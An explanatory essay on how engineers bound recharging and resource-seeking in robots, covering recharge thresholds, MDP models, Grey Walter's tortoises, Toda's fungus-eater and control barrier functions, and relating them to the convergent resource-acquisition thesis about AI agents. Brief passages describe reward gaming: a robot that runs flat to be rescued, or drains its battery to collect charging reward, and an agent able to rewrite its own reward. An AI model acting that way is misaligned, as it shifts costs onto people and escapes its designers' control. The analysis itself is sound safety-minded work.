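# How engineers limit self-maintenance and resource-seeking in deployed robots, and what this shows about more general AI agents

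## Why robots must look after themselves, and why this bears on an argument about AI

A robot's self-maintenance is whatever it does to stay able to work, such as recharging its battery, reporting faults and getting repaired. Any mobile robot that carries its own energy needs some self-maintenance, because its battery drains whether or not the job is finished. Engineers have built recharging into vacuum cleaners, warehouse vehicles and driverless cars, with limits on things like which charger a robot may use and who can call it back. Those limits are also relevant to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers argue that capable AI systems will tend to gather resources whatever goals people give them, and a robot that leaves its work to recharge looks like an everyday example.

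### A vacuum cleaner that stops to recharge

A robot vacuum runs low on battery halfway through cleaning a flat. It stops, drives to its dock, charges, and then cleans the remaining rooms. Matter, a common standard for smart-home devices, specifies what a robot vacuum must report and which commands it must accept. Matter.js, an open-source implementation, reproduces the definitions from version 1.5.1 of the standard.

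One state on the list, "running", covers the robot's task, cleaning. Several others cover the upkeep that supports this task: heading for the charger, charging, emptying the dust bin, washing the mop and refilling the water tank. The operator, the person or organisation entitled to give the robot orders and to stop it, gives the commands. A user can pause the robot, let it resume, or send it home.

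*RVC Operational State*, the data file in which the Connectivity Standards Alliance, the body behind Matter, defines these states for robotic vacuum cleaners, separates the robot's task, its upkeep and the user's authority in small ways. A robot that went to the dock in the middle of a clean may resume cleaning afterwards. A robot on the dock with no unfinished job must respond to a resume command with an error and do nothing more. When the user orders the robot home, it must set off for the dock if its current state allows, and it switches to an idle mode after docking. The order therefore ends the run, whereas a low battery may only interrupt it. The go-home command was added in the file's second revision.

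The standard has error codes that the robot reports when it cannot find or reach the dock, when its battery is too low to continue, or when it is stuck and needs a person. The standard's own list has no state for seeking power anywhere except the dock, though manufacturers may add states. Resource-seeking means acting to obtain energy, parts, space, computing power or money, and the only form of it in the standard's list is going to the dock to charge. A bound is any design feature that limits which resources a robot may seek, how much, when or by what means. Examples include charging only at the dock and a command that calls the robot off.

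A battery's state of charge is the energy left in it, as a percentage of its capacity. The reserve is the charge a robot must keep to reach a charger or a safe place. In *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) simulated a robot with a 2.8 ampere-hour battery that draws 2 amperes while driving and needs about 85 seconds to get from its work to its charger. The trip therefore uses about 0.047 ampere-hours, or 1.7 per cent of the battery. This is the minimum reserve, with no margin for a closed door or an ageing battery. The recharge threshold is the state of charge at which a rule sends the robot to charge, and a sensible designer sets it at or above the reserve.

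Fleet control is central software that assigns jobs, routes and charging to a group of robots. Where many robots share a few chargers, it may decide when each one charges, and a robot may then make no decisions about its own upkeep.

### How charging can pay when it earns nothing

Researchers can model the choice between working and charging as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For the vacuum cleaner, a state might combine the robot's position, its battery level and the rooms that are still dirty. The actions are to clean, to drive to the dock and to charge. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Cleaning a rug might have a 95% chance of leaving the rug clean and the battery slightly emptier, and a 5% chance of jamming a wheel. The designer assigns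 a numerical reward to each outcome, say 1 for each clean room and 0 for everything else.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Wawerla and Vaughan used a discount factor of 0.9997 per second in one of their simulations, which makes a unit of work done an hour from now worth about a third of a unit done now.

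Charging earns no reward in this model, but a good controller will often choose it anyway. Suppose the robot has enough charge to clean one more room. It can clean that room now and strand itself, for a total reward of 1, or it can spend one step charging and then clean three rooms before it stops for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second plan is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44, so the robot should charge. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same plan is worth 0.875, so the robot should clean the one room now.

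The reward has no term for the battery or the robot's survival. According to Wawerla and Vaughan, a rational robot and its owner aim to maximize the reward from the work, regardless of how long the robot lasts. They call this a key difference between robots and animals.

A robot can also fail by spending too much time on upkeep. Pfeifer and Scheier, in the textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, describe a robot that collects soda cans but cannot do so while it charges. If it charges for too long, the cans pile up until it could never clear them, even if it spent all its spare time collecting. They call this an irrecoverable deficit and count a robot as self-sufficient only if it can avoid one, so keeping the battery full is not enough.

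### Grey Walter's tortoises

People had the idea of a robot that recharges itself before there was good evidence of one doing it. In December 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two small wheeled machines, Elmer and Elsie, which became famous as tortoises. According to Boden's *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, Walter built them as models of very simple nervous systems, using war-surplus items and bits of old alarm clocks.

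Each tortoise had a photocell that turned with its front wheel, and Walter (1953) explains in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* how light steered the machine. In the dark, one motor kept the wheel and photocell turning while another drove the tortoise forward at half speed, so it wandered in loops. Moderate light stopped the turning and raised the drive to full speed, so the tortoise ran towards the lamp. Stronger light restarted the turning at half speed, and the tortoise swerved away.

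Recharging was supposed to follow from a quirk of this circuit. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reconstructs the scheme from Walter's papers. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp in a hutch. When the battery was fresh, the lamp was bright enough to repel the tortoise. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers would weaken until the tortoise no longer swerved away and drove straight in. The charger would hold it still until the battery was full, and the lamp would then repel it again. No part of the machine measured the battery's charge, so the recharge threshold was the point at which the electronics became too weak to react to a bright lamp.

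Holland found no record that the tortoises' whole recharging cycle ever worked, although popular accounts such as Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* still describe them returning to the hutch to recharge, and a 1950 BBC newsreel said that Elsie did. Photographs do show Elsie getting into the hutch, but someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the newsreel's final run to produce a straight path. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a set of notes on the circuits, adds that nobody has seen the recharging behaviour in the one restored tortoise or in the replicas, though it may only need finer adjustment. Walter conceded in print that most of the machines, left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger.

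So the tortoises are good evidence that people had the idea by 1949, but poor evidence that it worked. They also had no task for upkeep to serve. A tortoise explored, and was meant to recharge itself so that it could keep exploring.

### Toda's fungus-eater

Masanao Toda, a psychologist at Hokkaido University, devised a task for an imaginary robot called the "fungus-eater". The robot is alone on a distant planet, where it mines uranium and gets its energy from wild fungi. Toda's first report on it appeared in August 1961, according to the list in the university's *Hokkaido Report of Psychology*.

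In *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, Toda and Miyamae (1967) give the robot a single goal, to collect as much uranium as it can in its lifetime. Survival is not part of the goal, and the robot should accept an early death if that brings in more ore. But staying alive usually brings in more uranium, so an onlooker might take the robot for a glutton that is anxious to live. Toda and Miyamae limited the robot's world to fungus and uranium so they could study the distinction between a thing's value as a means and its value as an end, which they thought decision theory had rather neglected.

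In the simplest version of the game, each step of travel burns one unit of stored fungus. At each step, with probability *p*, the robot finds a fungus on one path and a piece of ore on the other, and it can take only one. Eating a fungus supplies *a* units, enough for *a* more steps, on which the robot would meet *pa* pieces of ore on average. It should therefore prefer fungus exactly when *pa* is greater than 1.

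If *a* is 3 and *p* is 0.3, their product is 0.9 and the robot should never eat. Starting with 15 units, it would walk 15 steps, pick up 4.5 pieces of ore on average, and starve. If *p* is 0.35, the product is 1.05 and the best policy changes to choosing fungus.

The robot's best choice then depends on its limits. With an unlimited stomach and no fixed lifespan, it should choose fungus every time, so it never mines. Toda and Miyamae treat this as a mathematical fiction, which it is, but it is also a clear example of a means crowding out the end it was meant to serve. If the robot has a fixed lifespan, it instead gathers about as much fungus as it needs to last to the end, then collects only uranium. If its lifespan is open but its stomach has a limit, it should try to keep its stomach full.

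Nakahara and Toda (1964), in *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4*, worked on a harder version in which fungus and uranium turn up independently of each other and life is finite. The game has states, choices, probabilities and a payoff, so it is a Markov decision process in all but name. Write V\* for the uranium the robot can still expect if it plays as well as possible, x for the fungus in store, and y for the number of fungi it still needs to reach the end of its life. When both are on offer, the robot should take the fungus if

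V\*(x + a − 1, y − 1) − V\*(x − 1, y) > 1.

The left side is the extra uranium the meal lets the robot collect later, and the 1 is the piece of ore it passes up now. Once y has fallen to zero, the robot has enough to last and should never again choose fungus over ore.

People do not play quite like this. Toda and Miyamae had students play the simple game, and a group of 24 who faced p = 0.3 kept choosing fungus when they should have ignored it. One explanation Toda and Miyamae offer is that the winning strategy meant leaving the game early and watching others play, which is dull, so the students had a reason to stay in that the robot does not have.

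The fungus-eater has a task and must maintain itself without an operator. Pfeifer and Scheier point out that it is too far away for remote control and that nobody is there to change its batteries or repair it. They also argue that a machine that finds its own energy is to that extent more autonomous, because it no longer depends on someone else for energy. This independence does no harm in a story about a distant planet, but a designer who makes a robot in a warehouse or on a public road better at looking after itself also removes one of the ways people could hold it back.

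### From chargers to general agents

Convergent resource acquisition is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek resources, because energy, materials, computing power and money help with almost any goal. On this view, agents seek resources as an instrumental goal, meaning a step towards another goal, even if nobody builds in a desire for them. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form. The worry is that sufficiently capable agents could take resources that people need or meant to withhold.

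A recharging robot illustrates the thesis only loosely. A vacuum cleaner and a uranium miner have unrelated purposes, yet both stop work to get energy. But the fungus-eater's appetite can be derived from its goal and its surroundings, whereas a robot with a fixed recharge threshold carries out the result of an engineer's reasoning. A household robot also takes only one battery charge at a time, from a dock that its owner bought for it. The thesis is about general agents, which can pursue many kinds of goals by many means, including means their designers did not list.

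Whether working bounds on robots tell us anything about such agents depends on why the bounds work. If engineers have found methods that would still hold in a machine able to plan its way around them, then decades of experience with docking robots is a reason to doubt the more alarming versions of the thesis. That experience would tell us very little if the bounds hold only because a robot vacuum cleaner has no way to unplug a lamp and use the socket. It could even support the thesis, if robots press against their limits more as designers leave more of the planning to them.

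## Deciding when to stop working and recharge

A robot must recharge before its battery runs out and strands it, but charging too often leaves little time for work. Many designers have the robot recharge when its battery falls to a fixed level. Varying that level with the robot's distance from the charger wastes less time, and a controller can improve on this by calculating whether a charge is worth the lost working time. The same calculation can be used to identify when a robot with no goal except its work has no reason to charge.

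### Fixed and distance-based thresholds

A fixed threshold has to cover the worst case. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, finds the work site farthest from the charger and sets the threshold at the charge needed to drive back from there:

threshold = (greatest distance to the charger ÷ speed) × driving current

The robot from the last section has a battery of 2.8 ampere-hours (10,080 ampere-seconds) and motors that draw 2 amperes. If its farthest work site is 400 seconds from the charger, the drive back uses 800 ampere-seconds, so the threshold is about 8 per cent. If the robot reaches 8 per cent while working only 20 seconds from the charger, it needs 40 ampere-seconds to get back and arrives with the other 760 unused. That charge could have powered just over three more minutes of work at 4 amperes. The designer could lower the threshold to suit a site 200 seconds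 away, but then the robot would run out of charge halfway back from the farthest one.

Some robots use a timer instead and recharge a set time after the last charge. A timer is easier to build but less accurate, because the robot may have used more or less energy than usual.

A distance-based threshold uses the robot's actual position. Before each leg of its route, the robot works out what it would need to reach the next site and then get from there to the charger:

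threshold = (distance to the next site + distance from there to the charger) ÷ speed × driving current + margin

If the battery holds less than this, the robot charges first. Wawerla's version has no margin and ignores the energy used by the work itself, which takes almost no time in that task. A real robot needs a margin, an allowance for the work, and a good map. With a distance-based threshold, the robot has only the margin to spare, so a blocked corridor is more likely to strand it than with a fixed threshold chosen for the farthest site, which leaves spare charge almost everywhere else.

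Wawerla compared the rules in simulation, on a surveying robot that had to visit a list of sites in order. The robot could recharge at a charger, or slowly from solar cells wherever it was, so a bad decision delayed it but never stranded it. In an example with five sites, the robot went to the charger five times under the fixed threshold and finished in 6,955 seconds. It finished in 5,742 seconds under the distance-based threshold and 4,446 under the best possible plan. Over 83,300 trials with 20 sites each, trips took on average about 48 per cent longer than the best plan under the fixed threshold, and about 13 per cent longer under the distance-based one.

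A rule that Wawerla adapted from a model of animal foraging came within 1 per cent of the best plan. The robot considers the sites it can reach on its present charge. For each leg, it estimates how much energy per second it would gain by detouring to the charger, and it charges now if no later detour offers a better rate. It may therefore top up a half-full battery when it happens to pass close to the charger, while a robot using a threshold would wait until its charge was lower. The rule also kept its lead when the robot's estimates of the energy needed for driving were wrong by up to 70 per cent.

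But all these rules specify only when a robot should charge, on the assumption that charging is worthwhile. Warehouse software must also handle cases where several robots need the same charger.

### The recycling robot

To decide whether charging is worthwhile, a controller needs a value for the work. The standard teaching example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from experience which actions bring the most reward.

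The robot's battery has two levels, high and low. At either level the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. At the low level it can also go back to its base and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but it uses energy and waiting doesn't. If the robot searches on a low battery, it may run flat, and someone then has to rescue and recharge it. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can, −3 for each rescue, and 0 for recharging at its base.

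Sutton and Barto give no values for the other quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. The discount factor is 0.9 per step, and the reward per step is 1 for searching and 0 for waiting. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.9. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low with probability 0.6; otherwise the battery runs out and the robot collects nothing on that step.

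Suppose the robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. Write V(high) and V(low) for the total discounted reward it can expect from each level. Then

V(high) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(high) + 0.1 V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 V(high)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(high) = 1/0.109, or about 9.17, which makes V(low) about 8.26. All of that 8.26 comes from cans the robot will collect after it recharges.

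To check that recharging is the best choice, compare it with searching once more on a low battery and then going back to the same policy:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 + 0.9 × [0.4 × 9.17 + 0.6 × 8.26] ≈ 7.16

Waiting one step and then recharging is worth 0.9 × 8.26, or about 7.43. So the robot should recharge, and even waiting a step first would be better than continuing to search.

If the robot incurs no penalty for being rescued, one more search on a low battery is worth 8.36, compared with 8.26 for recharging. If it always searches on a low battery, its expected reward from that level rises to 8.62, while recharging is worth only 8.41. Searching is better because the rescuers bring the battery back to high. Running flat is therefore another way to get a charge, and the robot may pick up some cans first. Someone still has to fetch the robot, but the calculation no longer includes their time.

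The choice changes at a rescue penalty of about 0.26, roughly a quarter of a can. With a search reward of 1 and a waiting reward of 0, the general formula is

switching penalty = b/(1 − b) × (1 − γa)/(1 + γ(1 − a))

where γ is the discount factor, a is the chance that a high battery stays high during a search, and b is the chance that a low battery stays low. With the numbers above, this is 1.5 × 0.174. If b rises to 0.95, the switching penalty rises to 3.3, and the robot should search on even though a rescue costs 3. A designer who fits a more efficient motor could therefore end up with a robot that takes more chances with its battery, without having touched the reward.

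*Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* (Farsang, 2020), an interactive version of the example, shows other changes of this kind. With one of the transition probabilities at 0.9, searching is the best action at both battery levels. When waiting gives the same reward as searching, waiting is also an optimal action at both levels. In the illustrative case above, a robot that received a reward of 1 per step for waiting could wait on a low battery forever and collect a total of 10, whereas recharging first would give it at most 9.

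Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding steps towards a goal, because an agent may find a way to take those steps without achieving the goal. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. Similarly, a can-collecting robot with a large enough reward for charging would earn more by running its battery down quickly so that it could charge again.

### How long to charge

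The recycling robot's battery has only two levels, so a designer cannot use the example to work out how many minutes the robot should charge. Wawerla and Vaughan treat time and energy as continuous. Their robot moves between a charger and a work site, earns reward only at the work site, and must decide when to leave work and how long to charge.

In this model, the robot should either leave work when it has just enough energy to reach the charger or keep working until the battery is empty. If it leaves earlier than it has to, it carries unused energy back to the charger and delays work that is worth more now than later. If it leaves with too little energy to get back, it runs out on the way and wastes the energy it spent driving.

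The charging time takes more working out. In their simulation, Wawerla and Vaughan used the robot described above, with a charging current of 2 amperes, a driving current of 2 amperes, a working current of 4 amperes and a drive of about 85 seconds each way. If the robot charges for t seconds, it takes in 2t ampere-seconds. The round trip uses 340 of them and the rest goes into work at 4 amperes, so the working time is

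w = (2t − 340)/4 = t/2 − 85 seconds

A charge of less than 170 seconds is useless, because the robot would have to turn round before it could do any work.

Take a job that the robot does only once. It starts empty at the charger and begins work after t + 85 seconds. Each second of work earns 1, discounted by γ for every second that has passed since the start, so the total reward is

R(t) = γ^(t + 85) × (1 − γ^w) / (−ln γ)

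Each extra second of charging delays the whole working session by a second and adds half a second of work at the end. The loss from the delay equals the gain from the extra work when γ^w = 1/(1 + k), where γ is the discount factor per second, w is the working time in seconds, and k is the charging current divided by the working current. Here k is 0.5, so the robot should charge until work at the end of the session would be worth two thirds as much as work at the beginning. With a discount factor of 0.9997, it should work for 1,351 seconds, which requires about 2,873 seconds of charging and fills 57 per cent of the battery.

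If the robot keeps going back to work, a longer charge delays every later session as well. One full cycle of charging, driving out, working and driving back lasts T = 1.5t + 85 seconds. The reward from endless cycles is the reward from one cycle, repeated with a discount of γ^T each time:

R(t) + γ^T R(t) + γ^(2T) R(t) + ... = R(t)/(1 − γ^T)

Wawerla and Vaughan found no formula for the best charging time, t, but a computer can try every value because the robot's battery gauge distinguishes fewer than 3,000 levels. The best is 1,219 seconds, which fills only about a quarter of the battery.

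The simulation results were close to the model's predictions. In trials of 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours, the charging time that earned the most was 1,170 seconds, within 4 per cent of the prediction. For the job done once, the best charging time was 2,880 seconds, against a predicted 2,873. The differences arose because the driving time varied by up to 6 seconds, so the robot had to carry a little spare energy. Like the model, the simulation assumed a constant charging current, which was the model's main simplification. The charging rate of a real battery depends on its charge level, temperature and chemistry.

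Charging a robot fully every time it docks can be a mistake, though designers generally assume it is right. Wawerla and Vaughan believed they were the first in robotics to say so. It is a mistake only if early work is worth more than late work. In their model, where early work is worth more, charging to about a quarter scores 751 and charging fully scores 413. But a robot that always charges fully spends about 32 per cent of its time working, compared with about 27 per cent for one that takes short charges, which has to make more trips. An owner who wants as much floor cleaned as possible by the end of the month would do better with full charges.

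### Running flat on purpose

The robot's other option is to keep working until its battery runs out and it stops for good. Skipping the drive back saves 170 ampere-seconds, enough for 42.5 more seconds of work. Wawerla and Vaughan compare the reward from this single run with the reward from endless cycles of work and recharging, and choose the larger.

The table gives illustrative results for their robot when it starts at the charger with an empty battery and uses the best charging time for each plan. A reward of 1 is worth one second of work done immediately.

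| Discount factor per second | Time for the value of work to halve | Reward from endless cycles | Reward from one run to empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | 39 minutes | 751 | 469 |
| 0.999 | 12 minutes | 157 | 125 |
| 0.997 | 4 minutes | 26 | 30 |

Recharging is better at 0.9997 and 0.999, and running the battery flat is better at 0.997. At 0.999, recharging is better only if the robot can take short charges. If every charge must be full, the robot spends 84 minutes at the charger before it does anything else, and running flat is slightly better, at 5.43 to 5.41.

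Wawerla and Vaughan simulated both plans for discount factors between 0.985 and 0.9999, choosing the best charging time in each case. In theory, the better plan changes at 0.9979, and the simulation gave a value close to this. At that discount factor, the value of work halves every five and a half minutes, and the drive to the charger and back takes almost three minutes.

Very few jobs lose value so quickly. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest rescue missions, where a robot may do better to use its last few minutes of battery searching than driving home. They also mention the Viking lander, which took a nuclear power source to Mars because it could not return to Earth for new batteries. Wawerla compares the choice to the difference between Pacific salmon, which breed once and die, and most mammals, which breed repeatedly.

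The robot makes the same decision on every cycle because each step of delay shrinks all rewards by the same proportion. If returning to the charger is best after the first work session, it is also best after the hundredth. Some other ways of discounting do not have this property. As Wawerla explains, people and animals in experiments usually discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay. Someone who discounts this way may prefer one apple tomorrow to two apples in 30 days, but prefer two apples in 130 days to one in 101. A robot that discounted this way could plan to recharge later and then drop the plan when the time came.

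The model also leaves out the price of the robot, so a robot that runs flat earns nothing more, but its owner pays nothing for losing it. In the illustrative case at 0.997, a penalty equal to less than half a minute of work, applied when the robot stops, is enough to make recharging the better plan. Most robots cost far more than that, so the case of running flat on purpose is interesting mainly because it helps explain why the robot recharges in the other cases.

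### Recharging as a by-product of the reward

Neither the recycling robot nor Wawerla and Vaughan's robot gets any reward for having energy. Energy is valuable only for the work it makes possible. According to Wawerla, Toda called this kind of value "induced utility."

A designer can therefore make recharging more or less attractive without mentioning the battery. Raising the discount factor towards 1 makes future work count for more, which gives the robot more reason to stay able to do it. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that an owner could tune the robot this way, but changing the discount factor also changes how the robot treats every other delay. A penalty for running flat is more precise because it affects only how the robot treats the risk of stranding. To switch recharging off entirely, the designer can remove the action from the robot's list or make sure that no reward is left to earn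 after the current job, so that a robot with enough charge to finish the job has no reason to recharge.

This control depends on the robot being unable to alter its own reward. Sutton and Barto build that into their definitions by treating the calculation of reward as part of the robot's environment, even if it happens on a computer inside the robot. They do this because the reward defines the task, and the robot must not be able to change it at will. This is easy to arrange for a can collector, but it is a stronger assumption for an agent that can rewrite software.

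A designer can also increase the induced value of energy by accident. Raising the discount factor to make a robot plan further ahead also gives it more reason to charge. In these models the effect is harmless, since the robot has one charger and a battery of fixed size. It is harder to say what the effect implies for agents with more ways of getting resources.

### Robots built to survive

Some researchers have deliberately given robots survival as a goal. In the 1990s, Andreas Birk worked with a "robot ecosystem" at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, based on an idea by AI researcher Luc Steels and animal behaviour researcher David McFarland. In the basic version, described in Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem*, small robots share an arena with a charging station and several boxes containing lamps. The lamps draw on the same energy supply as the charging station, and the researchers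 called the boxes "competitors". When a robot knocks against a box, the lamp inside dims for a while, which leaves more energy for the robots.

The robots' work was to knock against boxes, and energy was their only reward. The knocking resulted from two separate behaviours, not from a program telling the robots to fight the boxes. They steered towards the light of the boxes' lamps, and they backed away from anything they touched. A robot would therefore drive into a box, retreat, and drive into it again until the lamp was too dim to attract it.

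In Birk's 1996 experiments, robots learned to choose between recharging and fighting off competitors, and Birk measured their success by survival. These robots worked to get energy, whereas the robot in Wawerla and Vaughan's model recharges so that it can work.

Both kinds of robot go back and forth between a charger and a job, so they look much the same, but they should behave differently if conditions change. If the owner stops rewarding the job, Wawerla and Vaughan's robot has no reason to charge, but a robot whose goal is survival still does. If energy becomes free and unlimited, the survival robot has no reason to work, while Wawerla and Vaughan's can work more. So a designer who makes survival the goal can get work out of the robot only by making its survival depend on the work. Rolf Pfeifer did a version of this with a simulated fungus-eater, which, as Wawerla relates, faced "unemployment"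 if it collected ore more slowly than its owner required.

The learning method also used energy as its measure of success. In Wawerla's account, Steels had a simulated robot try out links between its sensors and its behaviours, such as turning towards the charger as the battery level falls. The robot ran each new link briefly, recorded its highest and lowest energy levels, and kept the link if the midpoint between them was higher than before. Birk objected that this was too slow for emergencies and added a faster signal, the change in energy consumption. A rise counted as bad, because a robot pushing against a wall draws more current from its battery, and a fall counted as good, because a robot that has just docked draws less. Wawerla found no performance results for the combined method, so it is unclear how much the faster signal helped.

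McFarland and Emmet Spier worked on a simpler rule for switching between work and refuelling, and tried it on real robots in 1997. As Wawerla explains it, the robot has a "deficit" for each thing it needs and a "cue" for how available that thing appears from its sensor readings. It multiplies the two and acts on whichever need has the larger product. For example, if the energy deficit is 0.6 and the charger's cue is 0.5, while the work deficit is 0.4 and the work cue is 0.9, the products are 0.30 for charging and 0.36 for working, so the robot works. If the energy deficit rises to 0.8 and the other values stay the same, the product for charging becomes 0.40 and the robot goes to charge.

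This rule fails if the robot cannot see a charger. The cue is then zero, so the product is zero however empty the battery is, and the robot works until its battery runs out. Spier's remedy was an "ambient cue", a small constant that represents the likelihood that there is a charger somewhere. In the example above, an ambient cue of 0.1 would be too small, because the product for charging would be at most 0.1 and the robot would still drain its battery.

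Spier and McFarland also tested the rule in simulation against several alternatives and reported that only one did better, and in only one environment. Wawerla reads the same graphs less favourably, noting that a strategy that estimated the cost of each choice generally did about as well, and that simply going to the nearest resource did remarkably well for such a crude method. Wawerla and Vaughan's more basic objection is that the rule reacts to the present moment and ignores the cost of switching. In their own model, the 85-second drive strongly affects when the robot should recharge.

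McFarland and Spier's more lasting contribution may be their plot of the robot's whole routine, with its energy on one axis and the money it has earned for its owner on the other. As the robot works, looks for fuel and refuels, its position traces a loop, which they call a basic cycle. The loop need not close, since a profitable robot starts each round with more money than the last. Money can grow without limit, but energy must stay between an upper and a lower bound, and a robot whose loop drifts towards the lower bound will eventually fail. The plot shows whether a routine can last, but, as Wawerla points out, it doesn't measure how undesirable each position within the bounds is, so it can't be used to decide what the robot should do next.

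## Treating the energy reserve as a constraint on the task

The robots in the last section recharge at a threshold or weigh each charge against the work it delays. A designer can also leave the task unchanged and rule out any movement that would leave the battery without its reserve. Control engineers have expressed this rule as a condition on the robot's speed at each moment. They have proved that, under certain assumptions, a robot that meets the condition never runs out of charge. Because the reserve takes priority over the task, the robot will sometimes abandon useful work to protect its reserve.

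### Persistification

*Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) calls the method "persistification" because it lets a task continue for much longer than one battery charge lasts. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks using Control Barrier Functions* (Notomista, Ruf and Egerstedt, 2018) presented a simpler version.

The robot runs two controllers. One handles the task, such as patrolling a building, and proposes an input û, which might be a velocity. The other takes û and sends the motors the input u\* that solves

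u\* = argmin ‖u − û‖², subject to Emin ≤ E(t) ≤ Emax for all t ≥ 0

Here u is any input the robot could use, and ‖u − û‖² is the squared difference between u and the proposed input, û. "Argmin" means the u that makes this difference smallest. E(t) is the energy in the battery at time t, Emin is the reserve, and Emax is the level at which the battery counts as charged. If the proposed input is safe, the robot uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the robot makes the smallest change to it that keeps the energy within these limits. The second controller needs no information about what the task is for, so engineers can add it to almost any task.

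The energy limits apply to all future times, but the controller chooses only the present input. A control barrier function connects the two. It is a function h of the robot's state, here its position and battery level, that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller accepts only inputs for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ, the gain, is a positive number. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at zero h may not fall at all, so a robot that starts with h at or above zero stays there. For h to count as a control barrier function, the robot must always have some input that meets the condition. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh.)

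In the 2018 version, Notomista and colleagues use

h = E − Emin − ρ(x)

where ρ(x) is the energy the robot needs to reach its charger from position x. This h reaches zero at the same charge at which a distance-based threshold, with the reserve as its margin, would send the robot home. A threshold leaves the robot alone until that point and then takes over completely, whereas the barrier condition starts to restrain it earlier and tightens gradually.

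### A worked case

As an illustration, take a robot in a long straight corridor with a charger at one end. Its top speed is 0.5 metres per second, and at that speed it uses 0.1 per cent of its battery per metre, or 0.05 per cent per second. It must keep a reserve of 10 per cent. With E as the charge in per cent and d as the distance from the charger in metres,

h = E − 10 − 0.1d

Assume that the battery drains at 0.05 per cent per second whatever the robot does. If v is the robot's speed away from the charger, then

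dh/dt = −0.05 − 0.1v

With a gain of 0.01 per second, the barrier condition is −0.05 − 0.1v ≥ −0.01h, which rearranges to

v ≤ 0.1h − 0.5

The table applies this limit to a robot 100 metres from its charger.

| Charge | h | Highest outward speed | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 0.5 m/s | Move freely |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | Hold its position or return |
| 20% | 0 | −0.5 m/s | Return at full speed |

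The robot cannot hold its position at 25 per cent charge for long, because its battery keeps draining and h keeps falling. If the task controller keeps proposing a speed of zero, the robot starts moving slowly toward the charger and gradually speeds up. It arrives after just under five minutes with 10.3 per cent left. A robot that leaves at 20 per cent drives at full speed for 200 seconds and arrives with exactly 10 per cent.

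The gain determines how early the constraint starts to limit the robot's movement. With a gain of 0.05 per second, the robot at 100 metres could move freely down to 22 per cent and would have to turn back at 21. It would get more work done but have to brake and turn more sharply. In the doctoral thesis *Control Barrier Functions For Energy Sufficiency In Mobile Robot Systems*, Fouad (2023) also notes that this choice affects how soon a robot abandons its task.

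In this example, the condition never requires more than the top speed while h is at or above zero, because the formula reserves enough energy for a return at top speed. The proof in the 2018 version is less realistic because it assumes that the robot can use inputs of any size. Fouad's later version requires only that the robot can reach the return speed its designer has chosen.

### Why the model assumes the worst drain

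A battery drains faster when the motors work harder. Notomista and Egerstedt deliberately ignore this and assume the battery always drains at the rate it would with the motors at maximum power. The real battery drains more slowly than that, so the robot reaches its charger with energy to spare. For the 2018 experiments, the team used the fastest drain rate its robots had shown over several discharge cycles.

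This caution complicates the mathematics of the 2019 version. There the barrier function is

h₁ = (Emax − E)(E − Emin)

which is positive between the two limits and zero at either one. The modelled battery responds only to where the robot is, for example in sunlight or on a charger, so the robot's input has no immediate effect on how fast h₁ changes. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore define a second function,

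h₂ = dh₁/dt + γ₁h₁

and apply the barrier condition to that. Keeping h₂ at or above zero keeps h₁ there too, and the robot's movements do affect h₂, because they take it towards or away from places where it can charge.

The barrier condition alone would let a robot leave its charger with barely more than the reserve. Notomista and Egerstedt add a rule that pushes the robot towards a full charge. The controller can break this rule and incur a penalty, but it can never break the energy limits. In simulation, the robot strayed less from its task in total when it charged fully, because it made fewer trips to the charger. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot did better with short charges because its early work was worth more, whereas Notomista and Egerstedt give departures from the task equal weight whenever they happen.

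### The experiments

The 2018 team tested the method on the Robotarium, a collection of small wheeled robots that researchers can program remotely. Six robots shared an arena of 130 by 90 centimetres, and each had its own wireless charger. Their task was to spread out so that every part of the arena had a robot near it. During the hour-long test, each robot recharged at least once, for 10 minutes, and all of them reached their chargers before their voltage fell below the minimum. The team scored coverage by the squared distance from each point to its nearest robot, and the score got worse whenever robots were charging.

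In 2019, Notomista and Egerstedt simulated a single robot exploring an area in which the places with enough light to charge moved around. The robot kept its energy within the limits, but its visits matched the intended pattern less closely than those of a simulated robot with unlimited energy. They then ran seven physical robots on a 4.5 by 3.5 metre Robotarium testbed, and their measured battery levels stayed between the two limits.

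*Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (2018) combined the energy limit with collision avoidance. Six physical robots with simulated batteries each went through two charging cycles. According to the survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), two more robots drove around the arena as moving obstacles, which the six had to avoid while working and while going to charge.

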